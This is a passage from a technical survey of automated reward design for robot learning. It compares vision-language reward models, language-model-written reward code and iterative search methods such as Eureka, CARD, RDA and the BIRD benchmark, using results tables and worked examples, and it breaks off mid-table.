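General-purpose VLMs have had little training in distinguishing a robot's success from a near miss. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open VLM to grade videos of whole episodes from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). Public robot recordings consist mostly of successes, so they created failures by cutting some videos short and pairing others with a different instruction. For example, a clip of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot.

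They measured accuracy by the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/N) Σ|r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

where r̂ᵢ is the model's grade for episode i and rᵢ the correct one. On 2,831 episodes with human-checked grades, their larger model was off by 0.67 of a grade on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, by 0.91.

Lee and colleagues then used the grades to improve existing policies on a real robot arm. One policy moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of attempts. Training raised this to 50% with RoboReward, 75% with a person giving the reward, and 10% with the Gemini model. For opening a drawer, success rose from 10% to 80% with RoboReward, 90% with a person, and 45% with Gemini. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the gaps between RoboReward and Gemini are large.

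One grade per episode is still a sparse signal. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a model that estimates progress at every frame, by minimising

L = L_prog + L_pref + L_succ

The first term penalises wrong progress estimates. The target for frame t of a successful video with T frames is t/T, which assumes that progress is proportional to elapsed time. Failed attempts have no such target, so the second term trains the model to pick the better of two videos, which lets it learn from failures too. The third term penalises errors about whether the robot has finished. On a measure of how well the model ranks failed, partial and successful attempts (1 is a perfect ranking), it scored 0.31 when trained on progress alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed attempts added as well.

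On a real robot, Robometer's rewards raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% with RoboReward's. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

### Reward code against AI feedback

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared four sources of reward: code, a direct score, embedding similarity, and a network fitted to a model's pairwise choices, which they call AI feedback. They tested these on hard web-page exercises (MiniWob-Hard), the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack, and three robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. Only AI feedback worked in all four settings, and embedding similarity did worst overall.

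The MetaWorld results show how much the verdict on code depends on what the code writer knew.

| Reward | Extra help for the writer | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Code using images, GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| Code using images, GPT-4o | Expert demonstration | 79% |
| Code using state variables, GPT-4o | None | 5% |
| Code using state variables, GPT-4o | Background knowledge of the environment | 76% |
| Code using state variables, Llama 3 70B | None | 0% |
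| Code using state variables, Llama 3 70B | Background knowledge of the environment | 10% |
| AI feedback using images, PaliGemma | None | 72% |

With help, GPT-4o's code did as well as AI feedback, within the margin of error. Without help, it nearly always failed, while AI feedback from PaliGemma, a much smaller open model, worked with images and a task description. However, AI feedback succeeded only 15% of the time on sweeping a cube into a hole, until the researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o. In the paper's comparison with human-designed rewards, AI feedback scored 89.9 on average and the human rewards 86.3, with the fine-tuned PaliGemma used for MetaWorld.

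These results date from 2024, and code-writing models have improved since. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to split each task into steps and write a reward for each step, without access to the benchmark's own rewards or success conditions. Once a fixed rule or a VLM determines that the robot has finished a step, the next step's reward takes over. The study trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks, with the same learning algorithm for every reward. Policies averaged 67.0% success with the expert rewards, 58.8% with the stepwise code and fixed rules, and 49.0% with the stepwise code and a VLM.

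Models that score progress from images did far worse. The best, *SOLE-R1* (2026), reached 11.8%, followed by RoboReward at 8.1%, the model from *Large Reward Models* (2026) at 6.5%, TOPReward at 4.5% and Robometer at 4.4%. A reward given only for finishing the task reached 8.8%, higher than four of the five models.

Differences in the starting policies help explain why this result differs from the real-robot successes. Lee and colleagues and Liang and colleagues improved policies that already succeeded 5% to 20% of the time. A policy trained from scratch moves erratically at first, and few of the videos these models learned from show such movement. RoboReward's training videos also all came from real robots. RoboStep had further advantages because its code could use the simulator's variables and its policies received the current step number as an input. On a subset of tasks, removing that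 input cut average success from 68% to 47%.

The 2026 comparison is therefore evidence against using ready-made progress models to train a policy from scratch. It doesn't overturn the 2024 result for AI feedback, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a reward network fitted to choices about the policy's own images. Generated code and VLM preferences can also work together, as in *CoRe* (2026).

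### Which to use

In a fast simulator, computing time usually determines whether to use reward code or a model's judgement. Reward code adds only a little arithmetic to each step, even with thousands of copies of the task running at once. If a VLM takes a tenth of a second per image and training needs 100 million steps, scoring every step one at a time would take about 116 days, and scoring only the end of each 200-step run would take about 14 hours. For this reason, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) had a VLM write reward code in *Code as Reward*. CLIP needs much less compute than a large VLM, but Rocamonde and colleagues still used four GPUs to render and score images and one for the learning itself. Fitting a small network to a VLM's choices avoids most of the queries, though the simulator still has to render the images.

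The case for using a VLM's judgement is stronger on a real robot. Steps are slow anyway, and nobody has the exact position of every object, let alone of every point on a cloth. The only inputs may be camera images and a sentence describing the task. Zhang and colleagues found that even in simulation, the VLM was better than rules at deciding when a step was complete in tasks with fluids (52% against 40% success) and deformable objects (32% against 27%).

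However, a gentle grip and a crushing one can look identical in an image, and a single frame can't show speed. Video helps only if the frames are close enough together. Robometer uses eight frames per video, so in a ten-second run they are more than a second apart, and a sudden jerk could fall between two of them. Code can read joint speeds and contact forces directly, provided the simulator exposes them, which is a strong reason to prefer it when the task description says "gently".

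Code is also easier to inspect. A reader can find a wrong height or a sign error in a few lines of Python, but mistakes in a neural network's reward only show up in testing. Training tends to expose them, because the policy learns to do whatever earns reward, including behaviour the judge rewards by mistake. When Zhang and colleagues added artificial errors to the step check, wrongly rejecting 30% of finished steps cut success from 94% to 66%, while wrongly accepting 30% of unfinished ones cut it to 22%. A wrongly rejected step can still be accepted at the next check, but a wrong acceptance gives the robot a bonus and moves it on too early. More frequent checking can therefore reduce success. On Meta-World tasks, policies succeeded 31% of the time when the VLM checked every 128 steps and 13% when it checked every 16.

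Klissarov and colleagues met a related problem in NetHack. Performance collapsed when they collected all the preferences before training, because the fitted network had not been trained on the situations that the improving policy reached. A learned judge therefore requires collecting new labels as the policy changes. The alternative is to train on a reward written in code and use the VLM only to rank the finished candidates.

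## Training policies and revising the reward

Ranking finished candidates is one step in a loop that most automated reward-design systems now follow:

1. Propose: a language model writes one or more candidate rewards.
2. Screen: a program discards candidates that crash or fail some other cheap test.
3. Train: the learning algorithm trains a policy on each remaining candidate.
4. Score: F or a judge rates each policy.
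5. Select: the system keeps the best candidate, or several good ones.
6. Revise: the model reads how training went and writes the next batch.

A button-pressing example in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows why the training step is hard to skip. The model wrote eight rewards from one prompt, and all eight ran without errors. After a million training steps on each, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never pressed it.

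### Eureka's search

Ma and colleagues used a simple version of this loop in Eureka:

```
prompt = instructions + task sentence + environment code
repeat 5 times:
    write 16 candidate rewards from the prompt
    train one policy on each and score it with F
    winner = the highest-scoring candidate of this round
    if winner beats the best reward so far, save it as the best
    add winner and a summary of its training to the prompt
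return the best reward
```

One search trains 80 policies, or fewer if some candidates crash. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, and each took less than a day on eight GPUs. Every candidate gets a single training run, so a candidate can win a round by luck.

Each round builds on the best reward from the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. The prompt keeps only that reward and its summary, so a poor round can set back the next. Eureka still returns the best reward from the whole search.

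The summary lists the value of every reward component at regular intervals during training, along with F and the maximum, mean and minimum of each. For the lifting reward exp(−10d) + w · lifted, with w too small, it might look like this:

```
reach:    0.11  0.46  0.74  0.81  0.82
lifted:   0.00  0.00  0.01  0.00  0.00
success:  0.00  0.00  0.00  0.00  0.00
```

The success row alone would only reveal that the reward failed. The component rows show that the arm learned to reach the cube and then stopped improving. Eureka's prompt includes three rules for reading such a summary:

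- If success stays near zero, rewrite the entire reward.
- If a component barely changes, training can't optimise it as written. Change its scale or temperature, rewrite it or drop it.
- If a component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

Under the first rule, we need a new reward here, and under the second, `lifted` is the component to revise. These rules are rough, though. A component can also stay flat because the policy earns all of it from the start, as with a bonus for staying upright. If we dropped that bonus, the robot might learn to fall.

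To test the summary, Ma and colleagues removed the component values from it and left only F. The average human-normalised score on the IsaacGym simulator tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest losses on complex robots. This score is 0 for a policy trained on the sparse reward and 1 for a policy trained on the expert reward.

### Checking a reward before training on it

Most of the cost of a search is training, and much of that training goes into rewards that turn out to be poor. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, try to avoid some of it with a method called CARD. The model writes one reward per round. After the first policy has trained, CARD stores its successful and failed runs, and it uses them to test each later reward. The reward should satisfy

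min r̄(successful run) > max r̄(failed run)

where r̄ is the average discounted reward per step. In practice, CARD accepts a reward if more than 80% of the comparisons come out right. A reward that passes goes on to training. If it fails, CARD skips the training and sends the model the share of correct comparisons, with details of two runs.

Sun and colleagues average over steps because many tasks end as soon as the agent succeeds, so failed runs last longer and can collect more reward in total. But training maximises the total, so in these tasks averaging can hide the fact that a reward favours failure. Suppose a successful run earns 1 per step and ends after 60 steps, while in a failed run the arm hovers for 200 steps and earns 0.5 per step. The averages are 1 and 0.5, so the reward passes the check. The totals are 60 and 100, so without discounting the arm earns more by hovering.

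Revision had uneven results in Sun and colleagues' door-unlocking example. The first draft of the reward listed an orientation term and a rotation term but computed neither. After one round of training, the model deleted the orientation term and gave the rotation term a rough formula, with a comment marking it as a placeholder. Success did not improve. In the next revision, the model replaced the rotation term with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal with the gripper partly closed, and success rose sharply. A third revision helped on this task and one other, but considerably worsened performance on two easier ones.

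CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, against 663,000 for Eureka. Its screen may no longer save much training with current models. During development work for *A Bird's-Eye View*, researchers used Claude Opus 5 to write rewards and checked whether each one scored a scripted expert higher than a random policy. The check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. CARD's test is harder to pass, because a trained policy's failures can closely resemble successes, but rewards that misorder clearly good and bad behavior now seem to be rare.

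### Keeping more of the search history

Eureka discards up to 15 trained candidates in each round, along with all the results of their training. Several later methods keep more of this information. For example, *REvolve* (2024) maintains a population of rewards and recombines the good ones.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, store every reward in a tree, where each child is a revision of its parent. To choose what to revise next, the search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

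U = Q + λ[√(2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v]

Q is the child's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1 and adjusted for how well the child's own revisions did. N counts visits. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. This estimate helps early in the search, when every score is near zero. The weight λ shrinks as the search proceeds.

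Suppose reward A has Q = 0.8 and six visits, and reward B has Q = 0.5 and one visit. If we ignore v, a λ of 0.5 gives A a value of 1.22 and B a value of 1.52, so the search tries B, which Eureka would never have revisited. Late in the search, when λ is 0.1, the values are 0.88 and 0.70, so the search returns to A.

The model then revises the chosen reward in one of five ways. It can change the structure, change the weights, borrow components from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason over the sequence of revisions that led to this reward, or write a reward with a different structure from those in other branches.

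*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes how R*, a 2025 method by Li, Hao and colleagues, makes a quarter of each batch of rewards by inserting a component from one stored reward into another. A program does this without calling the language model. R* also adjusts the numbers in each reward. The language model writes small critic programs that compare segments of recorded runs, and R* uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit the numbers until the reward ranks the segments as the critics do. For the cube, a critic that ranks lifting above hovering would lead R* to increase w before anyone trained another policy.

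*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of reward components that it improves from round to round, and builds each reward as a weighted sum of components from the pool. The model can add, delete, modify or rewrite one component without changing the others. Each weight combines the model's assessment of the component with the correlation between that component and the policy's score during training. To keep one bad round from harming the next, MLREF returns to the previous pool if every new version scores well below the best so far.

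*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards and varies the instructions to the model. It uses an "Explorer" prompt to get new structures, a "Guardian" prompt to get small changes that stabilise the best reward, and an "Evolver" prompt to get combinations of two good rewards. The first round uses none of these prompts. In the second round, they produce 12, 2 and 2 of the 16 candidates respectively, and by the fifth round the split is 0, 8 and 8. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, the Explorer's rewards averaged 4.9 and the Guardian's 18.8.

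All three groups report higher averages than Eureka's with about the same number of trained policies, but a single task dominates their IsaacGym averages. The human-normalised score divides by the gap between the results of policies trained with the expert reward and those trained with the sparse reward. For opening a cabinet, Gao and colleagues measured success rates of 11% with the expert reward and 4% with the sparse one, a gap of 0.07. A policy that always opens the cabinet therefore scores nearly 14, while most other task scores lie between 0.5 and 2.5. The table shows each average with the cabinet task and, in brackets, without it.

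| Study and reward-writing model | Eureka | RF-Agent | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 (0.83) | 1.70 (1.25) | |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 2.00 (1.19) | 2.68 (1.34) | |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.14 (1.64) | 2.63 (1.49) | MLREF 3.29 (1.56) |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max | 1.46 (1.13) | 2.15 (1.26) | R2E 2.49 (1.36) |

Liu and colleagues report a 25% improvement over RF-Agent. Without the cabinet task, most of that improvement disappears and Eureka outperforms both methods. On ten two-handed tasks, MLREF averaged 71% success against Eureka's 66%, although it had the best result on only two of them. R2E's lead also shrinks without the cabinet task, but it had the highest mean on all six IsaacGym tasks.

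Excluding the cabinet task, RF-Agent's advantage over Eureka is 0.42 with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the four models, and between −0.15 and 0.15 with the other three. An elaborate search may mainly compensate for a language model that is weak at writing rewards, though the studies also trained their policies for different lengths of time. Liu and colleagues' tests on three tasks are consistent with this explanation. Removing the pool reduced performance to 73% of the full method's, while replacing the language model with the older GPT-4o reduced it to 41%.

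### Reusing trained policies

Eureka trains every policy from scratch, so each simulated robot has to relearn how to stand or reach before the new reward can make a difference. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, avoid some of this repetition with a method called ROSKA. Each new candidate starts from a blend of the best policy so far and a random network:

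θ = α · θ_best + (1 − α) · θ_random

Here θ stands for the network's weights. Setting α to 1 copies the old policy, and setting it to 0 starts from scratch. A straight copy can learn slowly if the new reward favours different behaviour, or if long training has left the network hard to change. ROSKA tries a few values of α with short training runs, fits a statistical curve to the results and uses it to pick the next value. Short runs are enough because good blends usually outperform bad ones early on. ROSKA also keeps asking for new rewards until one beats the current best, instead of stopping after a fixed number.

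Huang and colleagues report that they used 89% as much data as Eureka, with an average normalised improvement of 95.3%. The saving is modest, partly because searching for α also requires training.

LaRes, another 2025 method that *A Bird's-Eye View* covers, trains several policies at once, each with its own reward function, and shares recorded experience between them. It stores every step a policy takes and scores it with all the reward functions, so all the policies can learn from the same data. LaRes gives the more promising policies more turns at collecting data. From time to time, the language model rewrites the weaker reward functions using the best one, and the policies trained on those weaker functions restart from the best policy.

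When training starts from an earlier policy, the score E[F(A(R))] reflects more than the reward R, because the training procedure A now includes all the training that came before R. A reward that only smooths the gait of a robot that already walks could score very well and still be useless for teaching a robot to walk. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward, or to compare it with an expert reward that had to train a policy from scratch, but not to someone who only wants the final policy.

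### Six methods under one budget

The gains above come from researchers testing their own methods. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced the BIRD benchmark and used it to re-run six methods in shared code: Eureka, REvolve, R*, RF-Agent, CARD and RDA, which uses a VLM to score rollouts. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. The 21 tasks were ten for a robot arm (Meta-World), five standard control problems (MuJoCo), four in assistive care, such as feeding a person (Assistax), and two for a humanoid (HumanoidBench). CARD ran only on the Meta-World and MuJoCo tasks.

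A standard search has five rounds of eight candidates, so it trains 40 policies. Each policy trains for a million steps, for a total of 40 million. On Assistax, where the simulator is much faster, each policy trains for 20 million steps, for a total of 800 million. CARD does not match the other methods' budget, since it trains only four policies and uses about a tenth as many steps.

The researchers had to change the methods to match their budgets. They halved the batches for Eureka, REvolve and R* from the usual 16 candidates per round to eight, and doubled RDA's from four to eight. They also cut RF-Agent from 11 rounds to five, which may have hurt it in particular, because a tree search needs many visits to distinguish between branches.

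Most methods performed about the same, with overlapping confidence intervals. REvolve was strongest on every group of tasks except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than a tenfold difference in training would suggest. Later rounds brought smaller gains. The researchers attribute this to the form of the rewards: most are weighted sums, and after the first round the model mainly adjusts the weights.

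It isn't clear why REvolve led. It differs from the other methods mainly in its larger population and its separate groups of rewards that evolve side by side, but neither feature clearly helped when the researchers added it to other methods. Part of REvolve's lead could come from its prompt, which described the environment with a condensed set of Python classes, while Eureka, R*, RF-Agent and RDA received the full source code.

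The learning algorithm also affects the comparison. For Meta-World and MuJoCo, the researchers deliberately chose a modest one because a stronger one solves several of the arm tasks with almost any sensible reward. Better training might make the methods look even more alike.

These results cover only one reward-writing model, robotic control tasks, and six of the 14 methods that BIRD implements. Opus 5's training data may also have included the public benchmarks. A more sophisticated search could help more with a weaker model or an unfamiliar task, as the GPT-4o-mini results suggest.

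### Thirty design choices and a simple recipe

The same researchers tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied. They used nine tasks with five searches for each combination. Four choices clearly helped:

- saving copies of the policy during training and evaluating the one with the highest return under its own reward
- giving the model summarised feedback
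- using task success as the score for comparing candidates
- showing the model the last four rounds of its conversation

The first of these requires no access to F and is useful because a policy can get worse late in training. The 26 choices without a clear benefit included tips on reward engineering, starting from the best previous policy, and providing the environment's source code. Some of them may have effects too small to detect with nine tasks. If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one would still appear to help by chance, so four is more than expected by chance, though one of the four could be a fluke.

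Feedback on individual components also showed no clear benefit, which seems to contradict Eureka's 28.6% result. Both findings could be right. Eureka saw the largest losses without this feedback on complex robots such as dexterous hands, while BIRD's nine tasks involve a simple arm and small simulated bodies. Opus 5 may also need less help than GPT-4, which Eureka used, to work out what is wrong with a reward.

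Starting from RDA, the researchers then tried 24 configurations on four arm tasks that existing methods had not fully solved. The resulting method, ERA-U, adds five design choices to RDA. The model describes its reward design before writing the code, and the system evaluates the saved policy with the highest return. The VLM judge gives a continuous score and receives state values as well as images. A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates by their return under the expert reward, or by Meta-World's success signal, instead of by the VLM's rating.

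The researchers ranked all the methods by comparing each search with every rival method's searches on the same task and counting how often each method scored higher. ERA-S came first, clearly ahead of REvolve. ERA-U came second, clearly ahead of RDA, but its lead over REvolve is less certain. ERA-S and ERA-U kept their places when the researchers left out the tasks they had used for development.

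This is good evidence that a few simple choices can match or beat much more complicated searches, but weaker evidence that the complicated parts are useless. The researchers tuned their recipe for this model and this code, while the older methods had no such tuning and mostly ran with smaller searches than their designers intended. The last tuning step raised the recipe's lead over RDA in task success from 0.01 to 0.21, but it added the saved-policy rule, turned off early stopping and roughly tripled the training steps all at once. ERA-U never uses F during a search, but its designers used task success to choose between configurations.

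### More rounds or more first drafts

A fixed number of candidate rewards can go into one large batch or several smaller rounds with feedback in between. Ma and colleagues compared one batch of 32 with two rounds of 16, and the two rounds did better on both of their benchmarks.

In BIRD's more detailed test, the researchers ran Eureka on the ten arm tasks with 16 candidates, split into anything from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made no visible difference on seven tasks, but the single round did worst on three harder ones (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object). With 80 candidates, one round of 80 did about as well as ten rounds of eight. Shrinking or growing the rounds as the run went on also made little difference.

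A calculation helps explain this pattern. If each first draft has a 20% chance of teaching the task, at least one of 16 will do so 97% of the time, and feedback can add almost nothing. If the chance is 1%, at least one draft will work 15% of the time with 16 drafts and 55% of the time with 80. But if feedback from the first eight drafts raises the chance to 5% for each of the remaining 72, the search succeeds 98% of the time. Feedback is therefore most valuable when first drafts rarely work and the training summaries help the model write better ones.

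Chang and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the size of each round separately. Their results, arranged here by similar totals, cover a running robot (Ant), a hand turning an object (AllegroHand) and two hands opening a pen (Pen).

| Arrangement | Candidates | Ant | AllegroHand | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 16 | 16 | 4.8 | 16.6 | 39% |
| 5 rounds of 4 | 20 | 6.1 | 19.1 | 60% |
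| 3 rounds of 16 | 48 | 5.8 | 20.6 | 65% |
| 5 rounds of 8 | 40 | 6.6 | 20.9 | 75% |
| 7 rounds of 16 | 112 | 7.7 | 24.1 | 92% |
| 5 rounds of 24 | 120 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 95% |

Five rounds of eight candidates did better than three rounds of 16 on all three tasks, despite using fewer candidates in total (40 versus 48). The difference on AllegroHand is well within the noise, however. Beyond 100 candidates, two extra rounds no longer gave an advantage.

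If several policies in the first batch already do well, the search can stop early or draw a few more reward drafts. Revision is more useful when every policy fails, provided the training summaries show how far each one got. In one of R2E's searches, for a task in which two hands lift a pot, every policy in the first round scored zero, and the model found a working reward only after receiving those results.

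## Designing and judging rewards from text alone

Most of the searches described so far rely on F to choose which reward to keep each round and to show the model how far the last attempt got. A user who has only a written task description needs another way to do both.

*REvolve* describes the reliance on F as a chicken-and-egg problem, since anyone who can write a good success measure could arguably write a good reward just as easily. The argument doesn't hold for the cube, where F takes a line or two of code (within 2 cm of the marker for the last two seconds) while the reward also has to teach reaching and gripping. It is much stronger for a task such as driving well. The hand-written driving measure in *REvolve* is a good example, because it gave similar scores to very different drives. In a test with heavy traffic, cars trained by the system lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000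 and scored 0.68, while a human driver completed all 1,000 and scored 0.75.

### Measures written by the model

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, have a language model write the success measure as well as the reward. Their system, LEARN-Opt, takes two pieces of prose: a description of the simulated system and a short objective such as "Open the cabinet door". It never reads the simulator's code. A run goes as follows:

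1. A mapping agent, which is a language model with a narrow prompt, turns the description into a numbered list of variables and actions.
2. A generator writes eight reward functions. Unit tests check that each one runs and returns output of the right shape and type.
3. The simulator trains a policy on each reward, runs it, and stores the results as a table with one named column per variable.
4. A planner reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a way to measure it. A coder turns the proposal into one Python function that computes the measure from the table and another that ranks the candidates. Together these form an analyser.
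5. The system repeats step 4 until it has three analysers. Each votes for a candidate, and the majority wins.
6. The generator receives the winner's code and scores and writes eight variations. Training and voting then repeat for five rounds with the same three analysers.

The vote protects against one odd measure but not against a gap in the description. Suppose policy A always holds the cube 4 cm from the marker. Policy B holds it exactly at the marker in half its runs and leaves it on the table, 30 cm below, in the rest. With the 2 cm tolerance, A never succeeds and B succeeds half the time. An analyser that averages the distance ranks A higher (4 cm against 15 cm), as does one that counts runs ending within 5 cm. Only an analyser that happens to use a tolerance below 4 cm ranks B higher, and the other two outvote it.

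Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt ten times on each of five tasks with gpt-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, and compared it with ten runs of Eureka. Eureka used hand-written success measures during its searches, while LEARN-Opt's final rewards were only scored with them. The researchers also tested a version of LEARN-Opt that searched with these measures. The table shows how each final reward performed when they trained new policies on it with four new random seeds. Each cell gives the average of the ten runs, with the best run in brackets.

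| Task and measure | Expert reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with hand-written measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 (4.52) | 5.59 (3.40) | 6.88 (3.38) |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 (0.34) | 0.75 (0.39) | 0.46 (0.37) |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 (7.82) | 5.30 (8.07) | 7.01 (7.49) |
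| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 (5.90) | 4.46 (5.42) | 4.53 (5.14) |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 (0.26) | 0.15 (0.52) | 0.16 (0.54) |

Each system's average run did worse than the expert reward on all five tasks, but the best of LEARN-Opt's ten runs beat it on four. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that automated reward design varies so much from run to run that users should run it several times and keep the best result.

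Following this advice requires someone to decide which of the ten results is best, and the researchers used their hand-written measures to do so. A user who has only the text would have ten finished rewards and no tested way to choose among them. The bracketed figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same four training runs to pick the best reward and to score it.

The last column is the fairest test of the self-written measures, since only the source of the measure changes. On the ant, the hand-written measure raised the average from 5.30 to 7.01 and cut the standard deviation across runs from 2.50 to 0.41. It also helped on the quadcopter. It made almost no difference on the humanoid and the cabinet, and the average got slightly worse on the cartpole. The best runs were about as good with either kind of measure. Self-written measures therefore seem to reduce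 the reliability of a search more than they limit its best results.

It is also easy for a model to write measures for these tasks. For example, the ant's objective is to run forward as fast as possible, and its description lists forward speed among the variables. The descriptions took human work. Cardenoso and Caarls adapted them from the documentation of a related simulator and filled in details from the source code, which LEARN-Opt is said not to need. The humanoid's description appears to contain a copying error, because it lists 36 observations, the ant's number, instead of 75.

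The cabinet description matters most because LEARN-Opt beat Eureka most clearly on that task. The description defines the drawer as open when its joint passes 0.35, the same threshold as in the hand-written success measure. So LEARN-Opt received the expert's definition of success for this task in prose instead of code. The researchers attribute Eureka's poor result to a gap between the objective and the source code it was given.

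### Video review by a vision-language model

A check on a package's final position can't distinguish a humanoid that throws the package to its destination from one that pushes it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents RDA, which is designed to make such distinctions. GPT-5 first splits the task into subtasks, using the instruction, the environment code and an image of the scene. The package task has seven, from standing upright to stopping the box within 10 cm of the target. GPT-5 then writes several rewards, each a weighted sum of components based on the subtasks.

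After training, RDA records three runs of each policy. GPT-5 looks at 20 images per query together with the value of each reward component over time. It gives every subtask a score of 1 (success), 0.5 (partial success) or 0 (failure), with a written explanation. The policy's score is the plain average over its K runs and J subtasks:

s̄ = (1/KJ) Σₖ Σⱼ sₖⱼ

RDA keeps the reward with the highest average. It then summarises the recurring failures, rewrites at most one subtask that was too vague, and asks for revised rewards.

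In one example, the policy leaned its torso on the box instead of using its hands. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and noted that the reward for moving the box outweighed the reward for contact. In the revision, GPT-5 multiplied the reward for forward motion by the smaller of the two hands' contact scores. A robot that pushes with only one hand or its chest therefore gets no reward for moving the box, whereas averaging the scores would still partly reward pushing with one hand.

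The hovering problem also appeared when a robot arm had to plug a charger into a socket. The arm carried the charger to the opening and stopped. GPT-5 pointed out that the closeness component had levelled off at about 0.72, leaving little to gain from pushing further. One revised reward adds a term with a weight of 2 that applies when the arm is gripping and aligning the charger. The term contains exp(−d / 1 cm), where d is the remaining distance. This exponential rises from 0.37 at 1 cm to 0.61 at 5 mm, where the benchmark's definition of success begins.

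Averaging the subtask scores can give a failed policy a high score. In the same example, the five subtasks scored 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, so a policy that never inserted the charger got 0.7. Partial credit is useful early on, when every candidate fails, but the most important step counts for only a fifth of the total.

Hojoon Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. They compared it with Eureka, which used the same model, instructions and training budget but revised its rewards using numbers alone. Each benchmark's coded check determined the success rate. For the alignment rate, GPT-4.1 watched videos of the final policies and rated from 1 to 5 how well the policies followed the instruction, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

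| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, sparse | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Human, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

(For the dense human rewards on HumanoidBench, the paper's text gives 0.08 and 0.25 instead, which doesn't change the order.)

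Watching the videos added little on the tabletop tasks, except that only RDA solved the charger task. On HumanoidBench, RDA followed the instructions more closely than Eureka but succeeded less often. The package task shows that a policy can succeed without following the instructions closely. RDA's policy reached full success within two rounds, when its alignment score was still only 0.30. Later rounds raised that score to 0.68, while Eureka's final policy scored 0.28.

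Most of the improvement seems to come from the video analysis. On the charger and package tasks, a version of Eureka that reused its best policy averaged 0.35 for alignment and 0.55 for success. Adding video analysis raised these to 0.82 and 0.83, and adding subtasks raised them to 0.84 and 1.00.

The alignment figures need some caution because they also come from a VLM. RDA selects rewards using one VLM's judgements of videos, and another VLM then grades the resulting behaviour from videos. The researchers used GPT-4.1 as the grader so that GPT-5 wouldn't evaluate its own selections, but two models from the same company may well overlook the same things. Eureka doesn't optimise for a VLM's judgements, so some gap in RDA's favour was to be expected. These concerns don't apply to the success rates.

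RDA also uses the expert's success measure in the reward itself, though not to judge rewards. Its prompts, which Lee and colleagues print, include the benchmark's coded success condition and an instruction to give a large bonus when it is met. In the first package reward, that bonus is 8, while all the other components together can add at most 1.1 per step.

HumanoidBench has no written task descriptions, so the researchers wrote their own. Their full instruction for the package task requires both hands behind the box, firm contact and a smooth, regulated push. The benchmark's designers wrote its dense reward without these instructions, which partly explains the reward's low alignment rate.

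### People's preferences

For tasks where even the researchers can't say exactly what good behaviour is, people can still compare two runs. In *REvolve*, evaluators watch pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, choose the better one or declare a tie, and tick boxes for what was good and what needs work. The ticked comments go into GPT-4's next prompt. The choices become Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In its usual form, the expected score of A against B is

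E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and after each comparison, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. If two policies both start at 1500 and K is 32, the winner moves to 1516 and the loser to 1484. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, updated after each comparison instead of fitted to all of them at once. Here the ratings belong to whole policies, so no one has to train a reward network on the choices.

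REvolve and Eureka each ran in two versions, one guided by people and the other by a hand-written success measure with training statistics. Evaluators who had not taken part in the searches then compared the best policies.

| Policy | Driving | Humanoid running | Robot hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | | |
| REvolve, guided by people | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
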